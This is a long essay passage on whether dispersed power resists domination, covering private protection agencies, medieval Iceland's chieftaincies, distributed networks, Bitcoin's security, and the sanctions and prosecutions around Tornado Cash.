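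People can leave a government more easily when there are many small ones close together. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for metropolitan areas with many independent centres of decision-making. Most reformers at the time thought such places were a mess and wanted to merge their police forces. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested whether bigger forces were better. In one study, she and Gordon Whitaker compared two small, poor, mostly Black suburbs of Chicago, which had their own police, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Chicago spent about fourteen times as much on policing its three neighbourhoods as the two suburbs did on theirs, but the suburbs' residents reported service that was about as good or better.

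Five communities are a small sample, and people may rate officers more kindly when they know them. Later work in 80 metropolitan areas also found little evidence for merging all police services. Small forces did well at patrolling, while larger organisations did better at running crime laboratories, so the best size depended on the task. These studies are evidence against the claim that divided authority is wasteful. They are weaker evidence on whether it prevents domination, because all the forces in an area worked under the same state's laws and courts, which could settle disputes between them.

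### Police and courts for hire

In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, proposed doing without those shared courts. People would buy protection from private agencies. Suppose someone steals your television and your agency traces it to a customer of another agency. The two agencies could fight, but fighting is expensive and their customers would have to pay for it, so Friedman expects them to agree in advance on a private arbitrator and accept its verdicts.

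Agencies would bargain over the law too. For example, one agency's customers might value having the death penalty at $20,000 a year, while another's would pay $40,000 to avoid it. The second agency could then pay the first $30,000 to use a court that never imposes it, and both would be better off. Friedman sees this as a way to get laws that suit people. It also makes the law depend on what people can pay, so an agency with poor customers would lose many of these negotiations.

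One obvious danger is that the agencies could join together and become a government. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Friedman says such a conspiracy might be practical if the United States had only two or three agencies. If it had 10,000, customers could hire other agencies to protect them from any group that started to behave like a government. He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000 because, judging from the police forces of his day, an agency with a million customers would be far too big. The country then had about 210 million people, so 10,000 agencies would have averaged 21,000 customers each.

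Robert Nozick, a philosopher who wanted a very small state, thought that even a large number of agencies would end up as one system. In part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he considers what happens when two agencies disagree about a case and fight:

- One of them usually wins. The loser's customers are badly protected, so they switch to the winner.
- Each wins near its own headquarters. Customers who live in the other's territory move or switch, and the two end up with a border between them.
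- They are evenly matched and fight often. To save money they agree to obey a third party, which becomes a court above them both.

In all three cases, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under a single system for settling disputes. Nozick's reason is that the value of protection depends on what other people buy. A loaf of bread feeds you even if your neighbour buys a better one, but a protector is of little use against a neighbour's stronger one. He then argues that the dominant agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights by methods it considers unreliable, provided that it compensates them, for instance by protecting them cheaply. He concludes that the agency has then become a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

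Friedman can accept the third case and deny that it produces a single system. Two agencies that share an arbitrator are still two agencies, and each may use a different arbitrator with every other rival. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 1992 that these arbitration agreements were the danger. In most industries a firm can ignore its competitors, but an agency can't sell protection if other agencies ignore its verdicts. Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* explains that a network of agencies strong enough to shut out outlaws could also shut out any newcomer that charged less. Cartels normally fail because members cheat or new firms enter. This one could ruin cheating members and new firms by refusing to deal with them, and could then divide the country into territories and levy taxes.

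Friedman answered in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that no one has to organise a punishment for outlaws, because an agency that settles its disputes by violence has higher costs and loses customers to those that don't. Cowen doubted this, since an agency might do good business by promising never to hand over a guilty customer. He also said that the number of independent bodies able to give a final verdict matters, not the figure of 10,000 agencies. If 10,000 agencies of equal size all obey one court of appeal, the Nakamoto coefficient is in the thousands when we count agencies but 1 when we count final courts.

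Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, distinguishes two kinds of boycott that Cowen treats as equally easy. Suppose arbitration costs an agency $5,000 and a fight costs $50,000. Boycotting an outlaw that always fights saves an agency money, so the agency needs no encouragement to do it. But if a lower-priced newcomer offers to arbitrate, a cartel member that refuses loses $45,000 on each dispute, while the benefit goes to the cartel as a whole.

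The cartel would have to punish members that agreed to arbitrate with the newcomer. If a member has ten disputes a year with the newcomer, refusing to arbitrate costs it $450,000, so it will obey the cartel only if expulsion would cost more. Caplan thinks it usually wouldn't. Most crime is local and cases differ, so two agencies can settle a case by themselves, and an expelled agency could still guard buildings and patrol streets. By contrast, a bank can hardly issue credit cards without a network such as Visa, though Caplan points out that Visa has to compete with other card networks.

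The later history of credit cards helps Cowen more than Caplan. Many of the same banks owned Visa and Mastercard, and both networks barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The rules lasted until American courts struck them down under antitrust law, in a case the government won in 2001 and again on appeal in 2003. The networks used the threat of exclusion against competitors, and a state had to stop them. Caplan returned to the subject with Edward Stringham in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), which uses case studies of networks before and after antitrust law to argue that self-enforcing rules don't make collusion easy.

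Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers anyway. But he thinks even a small chance of a cartel with all the weapons is enough to put most people off, and suggests private law under a government that does only antitrust and national defence. This is sensible, but it abandons the idea that competition can control force without a monopolist. The government in Hanson's scheme would have to be stronger than the agencies combined, and only public opinion would limit it.

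### Iceland without a king

Friedman's main historical example is Iceland from about 930 to 1262, which had courts and a parliament but no king, police or army. Its leaders were chieftains, and a chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. It carried a vote in the lawmaking council and the right to appoint judges. The historian Jesse Byock writes in *Viking Age Iceland* that buying a chieftaincy was only the first step, because a chieftain also needed followers. Farmers chose their chieftain and could switch to another by declaring it in front of witnesses. A farmer who won a case but was too weak to enforce the verdict could turn to a chieftain, who expected payment. Byock thinks the market in chieftaincies kept the country stable in its early centuries, because an ambitious farmer could buy a chieftaincy without having to overthrow anyone.

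Few medieval Icelanders could choose their chieftain. Włodzimierz Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, cites a medieval count of 4,560 farmers with full rights, in a population of perhaps 60,000. Servants and labourers automatically belonged to their master's chieftain, and the courts could outlaw an able-bodied person who had no household. A farmer also needed special permission to follow a chieftain from another quarter of the country. Tenants had the legal right to choose, but some had a chieftain as their landlord. Historians disagree about how many tenants there were and how free they were. Orri Vésteinsson counts 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and thinks the tenants were free only in a technical sense. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century and considers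 them fairly independent.

Control of the chieftaincies became more concentrated from the late twelfth century. Sverrir Jakobsson (2016), in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*, describes how Guðmundr Þorvaldsson gained control of two of them in a northern district in 1190 and abolished its spring assembly, supposedly to avoid conflict. In the same year the archbishop in Norway banned priests from holding chieftaincies. Almost half of the chieftains had been priests in 1143, and the ban took some families out of politics, which helped their rivals. Alliances and marriages caused much of the remaining concentration, and by 1220 a few families ruled most of the country. Legal ownership had changed little, because the new lords governed on behalf of other chieftains who still owned their offices. Counting the legal owners would have missed the concentration, as with the firm that secretly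 runs two of five companies.

The families then fought one another. Snorri Sturluson, a chieftain now better known as a historian and poet, was killed in 1241 by his former son-in-law's men, after the Norwegian king had accused him of treachery. By 1247 the two strongest surviving lords had asked the king to settle their dispute, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler, region by region. Friedman calculated that even in these decades, which Icelanders found intolerably violent, the rate of killing was roughly the same as the American murder rate of the 1970s.

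Explanations for the system's end vary. Friedman blames the growing concentration of wealth and the foreign idea of kingship. Other libertarians, including Roderick Long in *The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (1994), largely blame the tithe, a church tax that parliament introduced in 1096 or 1097. Churches stood on private farms, and their owners, many of them chieftains, kept much of the money. A farmer who changed chieftains still had to pay the tithe, so competition didn't restrain income from it. The economist Birgir Þór Runólfsson, in *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking* (1991), similarly argues that chieftains became local monopolists by selling law and religion together, and then fought for territory until few were left. The anthropologist Paul Durrenberger (1988) thinks the chieftains wanted an impossible society, one with ranks but no state. In 1262 they gave up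 their authority but insisted that Norway send trading ships, which brought the luxuries a chieftain needed. Jakobsson puts more weight on the church's example of ruling by territory, and on the instability of lordships that had no basis in tradition or law.

Blaming the tithe for the system's failure is a weaker defence of private law than libertarians suggest. The tithe was about ninety years old when the lordships appeared, so it can't by itself explain when they arose. Jakobsson writes that a bishop, a priest and the law-speaker, who recited the law in parliament, persuaded the farmers there to accept it. No foreign king imposed it. If the tithe ruined the system, the system had no way to stop influential members from obtaining an income that didn't depend on keeping followers.

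For a while, events followed Nozick's second case, with one lord in each district and borders between them. Events didn't match Cowen's picture of a stable cartel, because the lords couldn't stop fighting. But Cowen also wrote that if there were many small agencies, they would form local governments that would merge over time, which is close to what happened.

Farmers benefited while chieftains competed for followers. Sigurðsson's *Changing Layers of Jurisdiction and the Reshaping of Icelandic Society* describes how chieftains gave feasts and gifts and partly subsidised their followers' farms. After 1262 the leading men no longer needed followers in the same way, so they stopped giving and bought up farms from their old supporters, many of whom became tenants.

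Authority stays divided only while no part of it can absorb the others, however many parts there are at the start. An American president can't acquire the Senate's powers by purchase or marriage. Icelandic law allowed chieftains to acquire each other's chieftaincies in both ways, and no one outside the chieftaincies was strong enough to stop a chieftain from taking over his neighbours. Farmhands had never had a choice of chieftain. By 1220 a farmer in Guðmundr's old district could still reject a chieftain in theory, but only one lord was within reach.

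## Networks and cryptography without a central operator

Constitutions and protection agencies try to restrain people who already hold power. Some engineers have instead tried to build networks that nobody runs, so there is no office for a ruler to seize or, as in Iceland, for a rival to buy. Their work began with a military problem, and people later used it for political ends.

### How many links a network needs

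In the early 1960s, American long-distance calls passed through a small number of switching centres, so a few missiles could have cut off the country's commanders. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, studied the problem for the Air Force, and his *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, and destroying the hub cuts everyone off. A decentralised network has several linked hubs, but a few bombs can still break it into pieces. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, so a message has many possible routes.

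Baran wanted to know how many links a distributed network needs. Connecting 324 stations takes at least 323 links, and with only that many, losing any one link splits the network. He called this redundancy level one. Level two has twice as many links, level three has three times as many, and so on. He modelled attacks on a square grid of 324 stations, gave every station the same chance of destruction, and counted as survivors only the stations in the largest group that could still communicate.

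If an attack destroys half the stations, at most half can stay in contact, and the links determine how many of the survivors do. With about three times the minimum number of links, hardly any survivors lost contact, even under very heavy attack. Having more than three or four times the minimum helped little. The network stayed connected until the attack reached a certain level, then quickly broke apart.

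An enemy might do better by trying to cut the network in two. Baran calculated the number of weapons needed to cut across 32 links if each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. A better than 90 per cent chance of success would take 288 weapons, or nine per link, and almost half the stations could still be working together afterwards.

These results assume that messages can take any surviving route. When Baran limited each pair of stations to three routes chosen in advance, many more pairs lost contact. He proposed dividing messages into standard blocks and letting each station decide where to send each block next from its own measurements of recent traffic, with no central controller. The Air Force never built his network, but the British computer scientist Donald Davies independently arrived at the same method, which the internet now uses.

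Baran's result concerns architectural decentralisation. The design protected the network from the Soviet Union but placed no check on the Air Force, since one military command would have owned all 324 stations and could have ordered them switched off.

The media theorist Alexander Galloway made a broader objection in *Protocol* (2004), arguing that the internet had not escaped control because every machine on it has to obey the same technical rules. Any two computers can exchange data without permission, but to find a website by name they use the hierarchical domain name system. Someone who controls one of its branches can make every site on that branch hard to reach. American authorities have often done this by ordering the company that runs the .com register to redirect a name.

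Names are a good example for Galloway because particular people can take them away. His wider claim is less of a problem for the dispersal argument, because domination, as Pettit defines it, requires someone who can interfere at will. Whether a rule allows domination therefore depends on who can change it. A rule that nobody can change gives no one that power, however inconvenient the rule is.

### Small machines and secret messages

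In the 1960s computers were large, expensive and mostly owned by governments and big companies, and many people on the left hated them. The blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), which draws on Steven Levy's book *Hackers*, describes a group of left-wing Californians who loved computers and thought they could free people if they became small and cheap. In 1973 some of them put a terminal in a Berkeley record shop so that passers-by could post and search for messages. This project, Community Memory, still depended on a mainframe in San Francisco. One of its founders, Lee Felsenstein, later ran meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, where Steve Wozniak showed the designs that led to the Apple II.

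The hardware hackers got the personal control over computers that they wanted. The owner of an Apple II could open, program and use it without anyone's approval, so control was spread among individual owners. *All Watched Over* notes that AI has moved the other way, towards larger systems in larger data centres. But even a personal computer protects its owner only while she works alone. When she uses it to pay for something or send a message, someone else's computer keeps a record.

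In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum looked for a way to make electronic payments that a bank could guarantee but not trace. His solution was the blind signature, which lets the bank sign a coin without seeing it. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a very large number. In a toy version, that number is 33. The bank signs by raising a number to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

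Suppose a customer wants the bank to sign coin number 5. She picks a random number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the 7, which gives 28. She divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5, since 14³ is 2,744 and leaves 5 when divided by 33. When a shop hands in coin 5 with signature 14, the bank can recognise its own signature. But it saw only 7 and 28 when it signed, so it can't tell whose coin this was.

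Chaum's bank could no longer watch its customers, but it could still refuse them. It had to check that nobody had already spent coin 5, so every payment needed its cooperation. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998.

Others drew more radical conclusions from his work. Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, circulated *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988. He predicted that people would soon be able to trade and sign contracts without knowing each other's names, and that governments would struggle to tax or regulate them. He accepted that this would help criminals, and even allow "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". He therefore went ahead knowing that there was reason to doubt premise 5, that spreading a resource does less harm than concentrating it.

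In 1992, May, Eric Hughes and John Gilmore founded a group whose members became known as cypherpunks. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Hughes wrote that nobody could expect governments or companies to grant privacy out of kindness, so cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away. He believed that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". Young (1996) recommended Baran's RAND memoranda, one of which covers secrecy and encryption, to the group's mailing list as background to the debate about cryptography.

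The cypherpunks won that debate. The US government classed strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and it investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad. It dropped the case in 1996 and relaxed most of the export rules in 2000. Secret messaging is easy to decentralise, because two people with the right program need nobody else's help. Money is harder, because a coin has value only if other people agree that you own it and haven't already spent it.

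### How Bitcoin replaces the bank

In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed a way to reach that agreement without a bank. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, describes a network that works as follows:

1. The owner of a coin signs a message that passes it to the next owner, and broadcasts the message. Anyone can check the signature, but it doesn't reveal whether she has signed the same coin over to someone else.
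2. Computers known as miners collect recent payments into a block. Each block includes a fingerprint, or hash, of the previous one, so the blocks form a chain and a change to an old block would show in all the later ones.
3. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that gives the block a hash starting with a required number of zeros. The only way is to keep guessing. Each extra binary zero doubles the average number of guesses, but checking an answer takes a single calculation. The network adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes.
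4. Other miners check that the payments are valid and that nobody has spent the coins before. If so, they start work on the next block. If two miners finish at about the same time, the chain splits until one branch gets ahead, and everyone then moves to the branch with the most work behind it.
5. The miner who adds a block receives new coins and any transaction fees.

Nakamoto considered giving each internet address a vote, but one person can acquire many addresses. The guessing, known as proof of work, makes influence depend on computing power instead, so a miner gains nothing by pretending to be a thousand miners.

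A dishonest buyer could pay for a car, drive away, and then try to replace the block that contains the payment. He would have to redo that block and every block after it, and then overtake the honest miners. Let *q* be the chance that he finds the next block and *p* the chance that an honest miner does. If *q* is smaller than *p* and he is *z* blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. With 10 per cent of the computing power, he would catch up from five blocks behind about once in 59,000 attempts.

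The car dealer faces worse odds than that, because the buyer may have been building a rival chain in secret while the dealer waited. After *z* further blocks, the buyer has found λ = *zq*/*p* blocks on average. Nakamoto weighs each number of secret blocks *k* by its probability, and calculates the buyer's chance of success as

P = 1 − Σ (λ^*k* e^−λ / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*)), summing from *k* = 0 to *z*.

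For a buyer with 10 per cent of the power, P is 20 per cent if the dealer waits for one more block and 0.09 per cent if he waits for five. The formula assumes that honest blocks arrive exactly on schedule. If we allow for their random timing, the second figure is about 0.18 per cent. Blocks also take a few seconds to spread, which wastes some honest work, and Li, Guo and Ren (2020) derive security bounds that take this delay into account. None of this changes the general pattern in Nakamoto's figures, which give the wait needed to bring the risk below 0.1 per cent:

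| Attacker's share of computing power | Further blocks to wait for | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20 per cent | 11 | 2 hours |
| 30 per cent | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40 per cent | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45 per cent | 340 | 2 days and 9 hours |

An attacker with half the computing power or more always catches up eventually, so waiting doesn't help. He still can't spend other people's coins or create money from nothing, because everyone else's software would reject the block. But he can take back his own recent payments, and he can keep other people's payments out of the record by ignoring any block that contains them. Nakamoto's paper doesn't discuss the second possibility. Nakamoto expected a greedy attacker to earn more by mining honestly, but that wouldn't deter a government that wants to destroy the system.

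A bank can freeze an account, reverse a payment or turn a customer away, but no single party can do these things in Bitcoin unless it controls most of the mining, which has become concentrated. Police can still arrest someone and demand her keys, and a government can still regulate the exchanges where people swap bitcoins for dollars. Bitcoin also gives authorities a public record of every payment. Nakamoto warned that if someone learns who owns one key, the record may reveal that person's other payments.

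The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does, so we should ask who writes it and whom they answer to. The cypherpunks' answer is that anyone can read open code and run a different version. This works well for an encryption program but less well for money, because a person who changes a currency's rules alone has nobody to trade with.

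In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. Most of the network switched to software that moved the money back. A minority refused and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic. Dissenters could leave, as the cypherpunks said, but the episode also supports Lessig, because people could change the supposedly fixed rules if enough of them agreed.

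### China bans mining

China provided the largest test of whether Bitcoin could survive an attack by a state. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country had about three quarters of Bitcoin's computing power in September 2019 and still had over 40 per cent in the spring of 2021. In May 2021 the government announced a crackdown, and provinces ordered Bitcoin mines to close. By early July the network had lost roughly half its computing power.

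Payments slowed but didn't stop. Bitcoin resets its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, and by the beginning of July blocks were taking nearly 14 minutes instead of ten. On 3 July the difficulty fell by 28 per cent, its largest drop ever, which brought blocks back towards their normal rate and made mining more profitable for the remaining miners. Many Chinese owners shipped their machines to the United States or Kazakhstan. Computing power was back to its old level by about the end of the year, and the Cambridge researchers found that over a fifth of it was in China again by September, apparently in secret.

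The network lost half its machines and kept working, as Baran would have hoped. But China acted alone, and miners could move to countries that welcomed them, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if the United States had joined in. The ban also affected Chinese users more than it affected Bitcoin. In September 2021 the authorities declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, and the large exchanges closed their mainland customers' accounts. People in mainland China could still send bitcoins to anyone, but they had few safe ways to buy them.

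### Sanctions on a program without an owner

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had predicted this kind of pressure in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They argued that a government seldom needs to reach a computer abroad, because it can act on the internet providers, banks and search engines within its borders. In 2000, for example, a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo objected that it was an American company, but it had a subsidiary in France, and it soon banned most such items from its auctions. The cypherpunks tried to avoid this pressure by building systems that need no intermediary, and Tornado Cash came close to being one.

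Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains it with a pool that accepts deposits of exactly 100 ether. A user deposits 100 ether along with a coded version of a secret. Later she gives the pool a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which, and the pool pays 100 ether to a new address. The more people have used the pool, the more possible sources an observer has to consider. The new address needs some ether to pay the network's fee, so relayers can submit the withdrawal for her and keep a small commission.

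The developers could alter the pools until 2020, when they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to change or remove the pools.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that criminals, including the North Korean state hackers known as the Lazarus Group, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Other people had legitimate reasons to use it. One of the people who later sued the Treasury had donated to Ukraine's war effort and didn't want Russian hackers to trace the gift to him.

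The pools kept working, but most people stopped using them. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) counted the pools' transactions on Ethereum and two other blockchains and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90 per cent within a month. Popular wallets disabled the Tornado Cash website or displayed warnings, and companies that connect users to Ethereum refused to pass on their Tornado Cash requests. Few people connect to a blockchain directly, so most depended on intermediaries of the kind Goldsmith and Wu described. The fall was nearly as large on the other two blockchains, which had weaker American ties, perhaps because their users relied on the same wallets.

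Falling use also made the program less useful. When large depositors left, everyone else had fewer people to hide among, which gave them a reason to leave too. Hughes had anticipated this in 1993, when he wrote that widespread privacy had to be "part of a social contract". Cristodaro and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether people had switched to other ways of hiding money, and they had no similar service without sanctions for comparison.

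In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues at the New York Fed also studied how Ethereum's participants responded. Both studies found that the number of transactions fell and stayed low, but they differ on net flows (deposits minus withdrawals). *Regulating Decentralized Systems* reports that net flows recovered for most pools and passed their earlier level, whereas Cristodaro and colleagues find persistent outflows. A few large deposits could raise net flows while most users stayed away, so transaction counts are the better guide to how many people still had a usable service.

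The sanctions also tested whether Ethereum itself would carry the payments. Since September 2022, Ethereum has chosen who adds each block at random, with each participant's chances proportional to the ether they have locked up as a deposit. Most of those chosen buy ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) finds that relays that had promised to follow the sanctions at first handled more than 80 per cent of the blocks sold this way. These relays didn't keep the promise perfectly, but only 0.21 per cent of the blocks from one of them, Flashbots, broke the sanctions, compared with more than 14 per cent from Manifold, which had made no such promise.

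This had little effect on the payments. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If 80 per cent of blocks exclude a payment, it waits an average of five blocks, or one minute, and has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of waiting more than ten minutes. In practice the delay was shorter. *SoK* (2022), a survey of defences against people who profit by choosing the order of transactions, measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. The share of blocks that ignored the sanctions later rose, according to the New York Fed researchers.

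A payment therefore gets through if a minority of proposers accept it, as long as the majority merely leave it out of their own blocks. If the majority also refused to build on any block that contained it, they could keep it out for good. Nobody organised such a refusal, and the Treasury didn't demand one. The sanctions show how the network copes with reluctant participants, but not what would happen if a government ordered the largest ones to reject other people's blocks.

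Some of the most popular coins on Ethereum do have an operator. Stablecoins are tokens that a company promises to exchange for a dollar, and the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze them at any address. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts more than 2,700 frozen addresses, which held at least $1.41 billion in Tether's coin and $108 million in Circle's. Over 94 per cent of cases had no matching name on the public US sanctions list. Many of these freezes may have followed police requests. But stablecoin holders still depend on the company's judgment, much as Cloudflare's customers do, even though thousands of independent computers keep the record.

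### The courts and the developers

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's pools. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, and Judge Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody had been able to own the pools or keep others from using them since the ceremony in 2020. He added that the sanctions didn't even stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The ruling applied only to the programs nobody can change. Willett suggested that Congress could update the law.

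The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The Treasury argued that this ended the case, but the users insisted on a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. That April, the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. By then the damage was hard to reverse. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their abstract, but their weekly figures up to June 2025 show none.

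Tornado Cash's developers have fared worse than the program itself. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court found that at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts had gone through Tornado Cash, and that Pertsev had discussed such thefts in chat groups and continued to improve the tool. He had argued that users were responsible for abuse and that he had no technical way to prevent it. The District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) states that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in. This reasoning is close to Lessig's view of software, because it treats the design as a decision that somebody is responsible for.

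Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, replies that nobody holds a carmaker responsible for a getaway car, and asks whether someone who can't change a program should answer forever for what others do with it. The car comparison is weaker than it sounds, because carmakers have to meet safety rules and put number plates on what they sell. Her question is harder to answer, although Pertsev chose to give up control when he already had reason to expect abuse. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that he left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, which his supporters hope the court will hear in 2027.

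In the United States, a jury convicted his colleague Roman Storm of a money-transmitting offence in August 2025 but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026, she had not ruled on his request for an acquittal. According to the DeFi Education Fund (2026), Storm's lawyers argue in a motion that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. The Block also reports that Chainalysis, which helped build the case against Storm, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

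Courts have had less trouble with services that had a clear operator. In 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer that held its users' coins, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Congress may settle the matter for developers who don't hold other people's money. Members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect these developers from prosecution, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

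Premise 4 requires that nobody can coerce the holders one by one. Tornado Cash's pools meet that condition because they have no holders, but its developers and the companies behind the wallets could be coerced. May's manifesto relied on people being able to hide their names. Nakamoto did so, and had left Bitcoin by 2011 without anyone proving who he or she was, but the Tornado Cash developers Pertsev and Storm worked under their own names.

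## Why dispersed systems concentrate again, and what slows this

Nobody owns Tornado Cash's pools, but such programs run on networks of machines that people own, and some people own far more machines than others. Premise 3 of the dispersal argument is that a resource, once dispersed, stays dispersed. Iceland's chieftaincies did not stay dispersed, and some engineers think that networks that pay their participants can't either.

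### Why large participants earn more

David Rosenthal, an engineer who blogs as DSHR, worked for many years on a system through which libraries keep copies of each other's journals. In *Economies of Scale in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2014) he argues as follows:

1. A participant's income is proportional to the resources it contributes. If doubling a contribution more than doubled the income, participants would gain by pooling their machines and posing as one.
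2. Costs rise more slowly than the contribution, because large participants benefit from economies of scale.
3. Profit margins therefore rise with size.
4. The network ends up in the hands of a few large participants, or even one.

Suppose a miner with *q* machines earns *q* dollars a day and spends 0.9 × *q*^0.9 dollars. With one machine, she spends 90 cents to earn a dollar, a margin of 10 per cent. With 100 machines, she spends about $57 to earn $100, a margin of about 43 per cent.

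A small miner could stay in business on a 10 per cent margin, so step 4 requires something more, which in Bitcoin is the fixed schedule of new coins. When large miners spend their profits on more machines, the same number of new coins is shared among more machines, and each one earns less. If income per machine falls by 15 per cent, the miner with one machine loses 5 cents a day, while the miner with 100 still makes about $28. A fall in the price of bitcoins has the same effect. Rosenthal notes that many smaller miners found mining no longer worthwhile in 2014, when the price dropped from about $1,200 to $320.

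New hardware adds to large miners' advantage. At that time the network's total computing power was doubling every three to four weeks, so a machine earned most of its money soon after it was switched on. Manufacturers served their best customers first, so small miners could buy the same model only after its most profitable weeks had passed.

A network could try to pay large participants less per machine. Rosenthal thinks this would work in principle, but the network has no information about participants' costs, so it would have to pay very little above some minimum size, and few people would join for such small rewards. Large participants could also pose as many small ones, which a permissionless network can't detect. If the income from *q* machines were *q*^0.8 dollars, a miner with 100 machines would earn about $40 under one name and $100 under a hundred names.

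The argument's weakest assumption is that costs keep falling relative to size. A big mine may use up the cheap electricity nearby, and big organisations are hard to manage. The last column of this table adds an invented cost of 0.001 × *q*² for these problems.

| Machines | Margin in the simple example | Margin with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 29 per cent | 28 per cent |
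| 100 | 43 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 1,000 | 55 per cent | a loss |

With the extra cost, margins are highest at about 60 machines, so a network of 6,000 machines would have room for a hundred miners of that size. Whether a network will concentrate therefore depends on how costs change for very large participants, not only on economies of scale among small and medium ones.

Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, expected some concentration. Rosenthal (2025) quotes a July 2010 message in which Nakamoto wrote that ordinary users didn't need to run the network's nodes, and that the few remaining nodes would be "big server farms".

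Concentration can also happen where nobody is paid and size brings no savings. Programmers can copy their Git repositories to almost any web server, yet a huge number of them use one company's site, GitHub. In *Search and Increasing Returns, or, No One Makes You Push to Github* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that people go where they expect others to be, and that search engines point everyone to the same place, which makes it still more popular. He thinks a better site can replace the first one to become popular, but that the change will be quick and will again leave only one or a few popular sites.

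### Two brakes on growing leads

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin asks why one company or country didn't take over everything long ago, as should have happened if size always brought an advantage. In his hypothetical example, one party starts with twice the resources of another, and economies of scale raise that ratio to 2.02 after a year.

How harmless that is depends on how the lead keeps growing. The natural logarithm of the lead rises from 0.693 to 0.703, or by about 1.4 per cent. If it keeps rising at that rate, the lead is fourfold after about 49 years and sixteenfold after another 49. If the lead itself grows by 1 per cent a year instead, it is only about fivefold after those 98 years. In the first case, any process that removes about 1.4 per cent of the logarithm each year would cancel the growth. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has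 measured such a rate for companies or states. But a weak opposing process can be enough to stop a lead from growing, and a slight weakening of that process can make a large difference over a lifetime.

Buterin identifies two forces that slow concentration. Large institutions suffer from diseconomies of scale, such as internal conflicts and the difficulty of coordinating distant offices. Ideas and technologies also spread as employees change jobs, competitors take products apart, and poorer countries adopt what richer ones invented.

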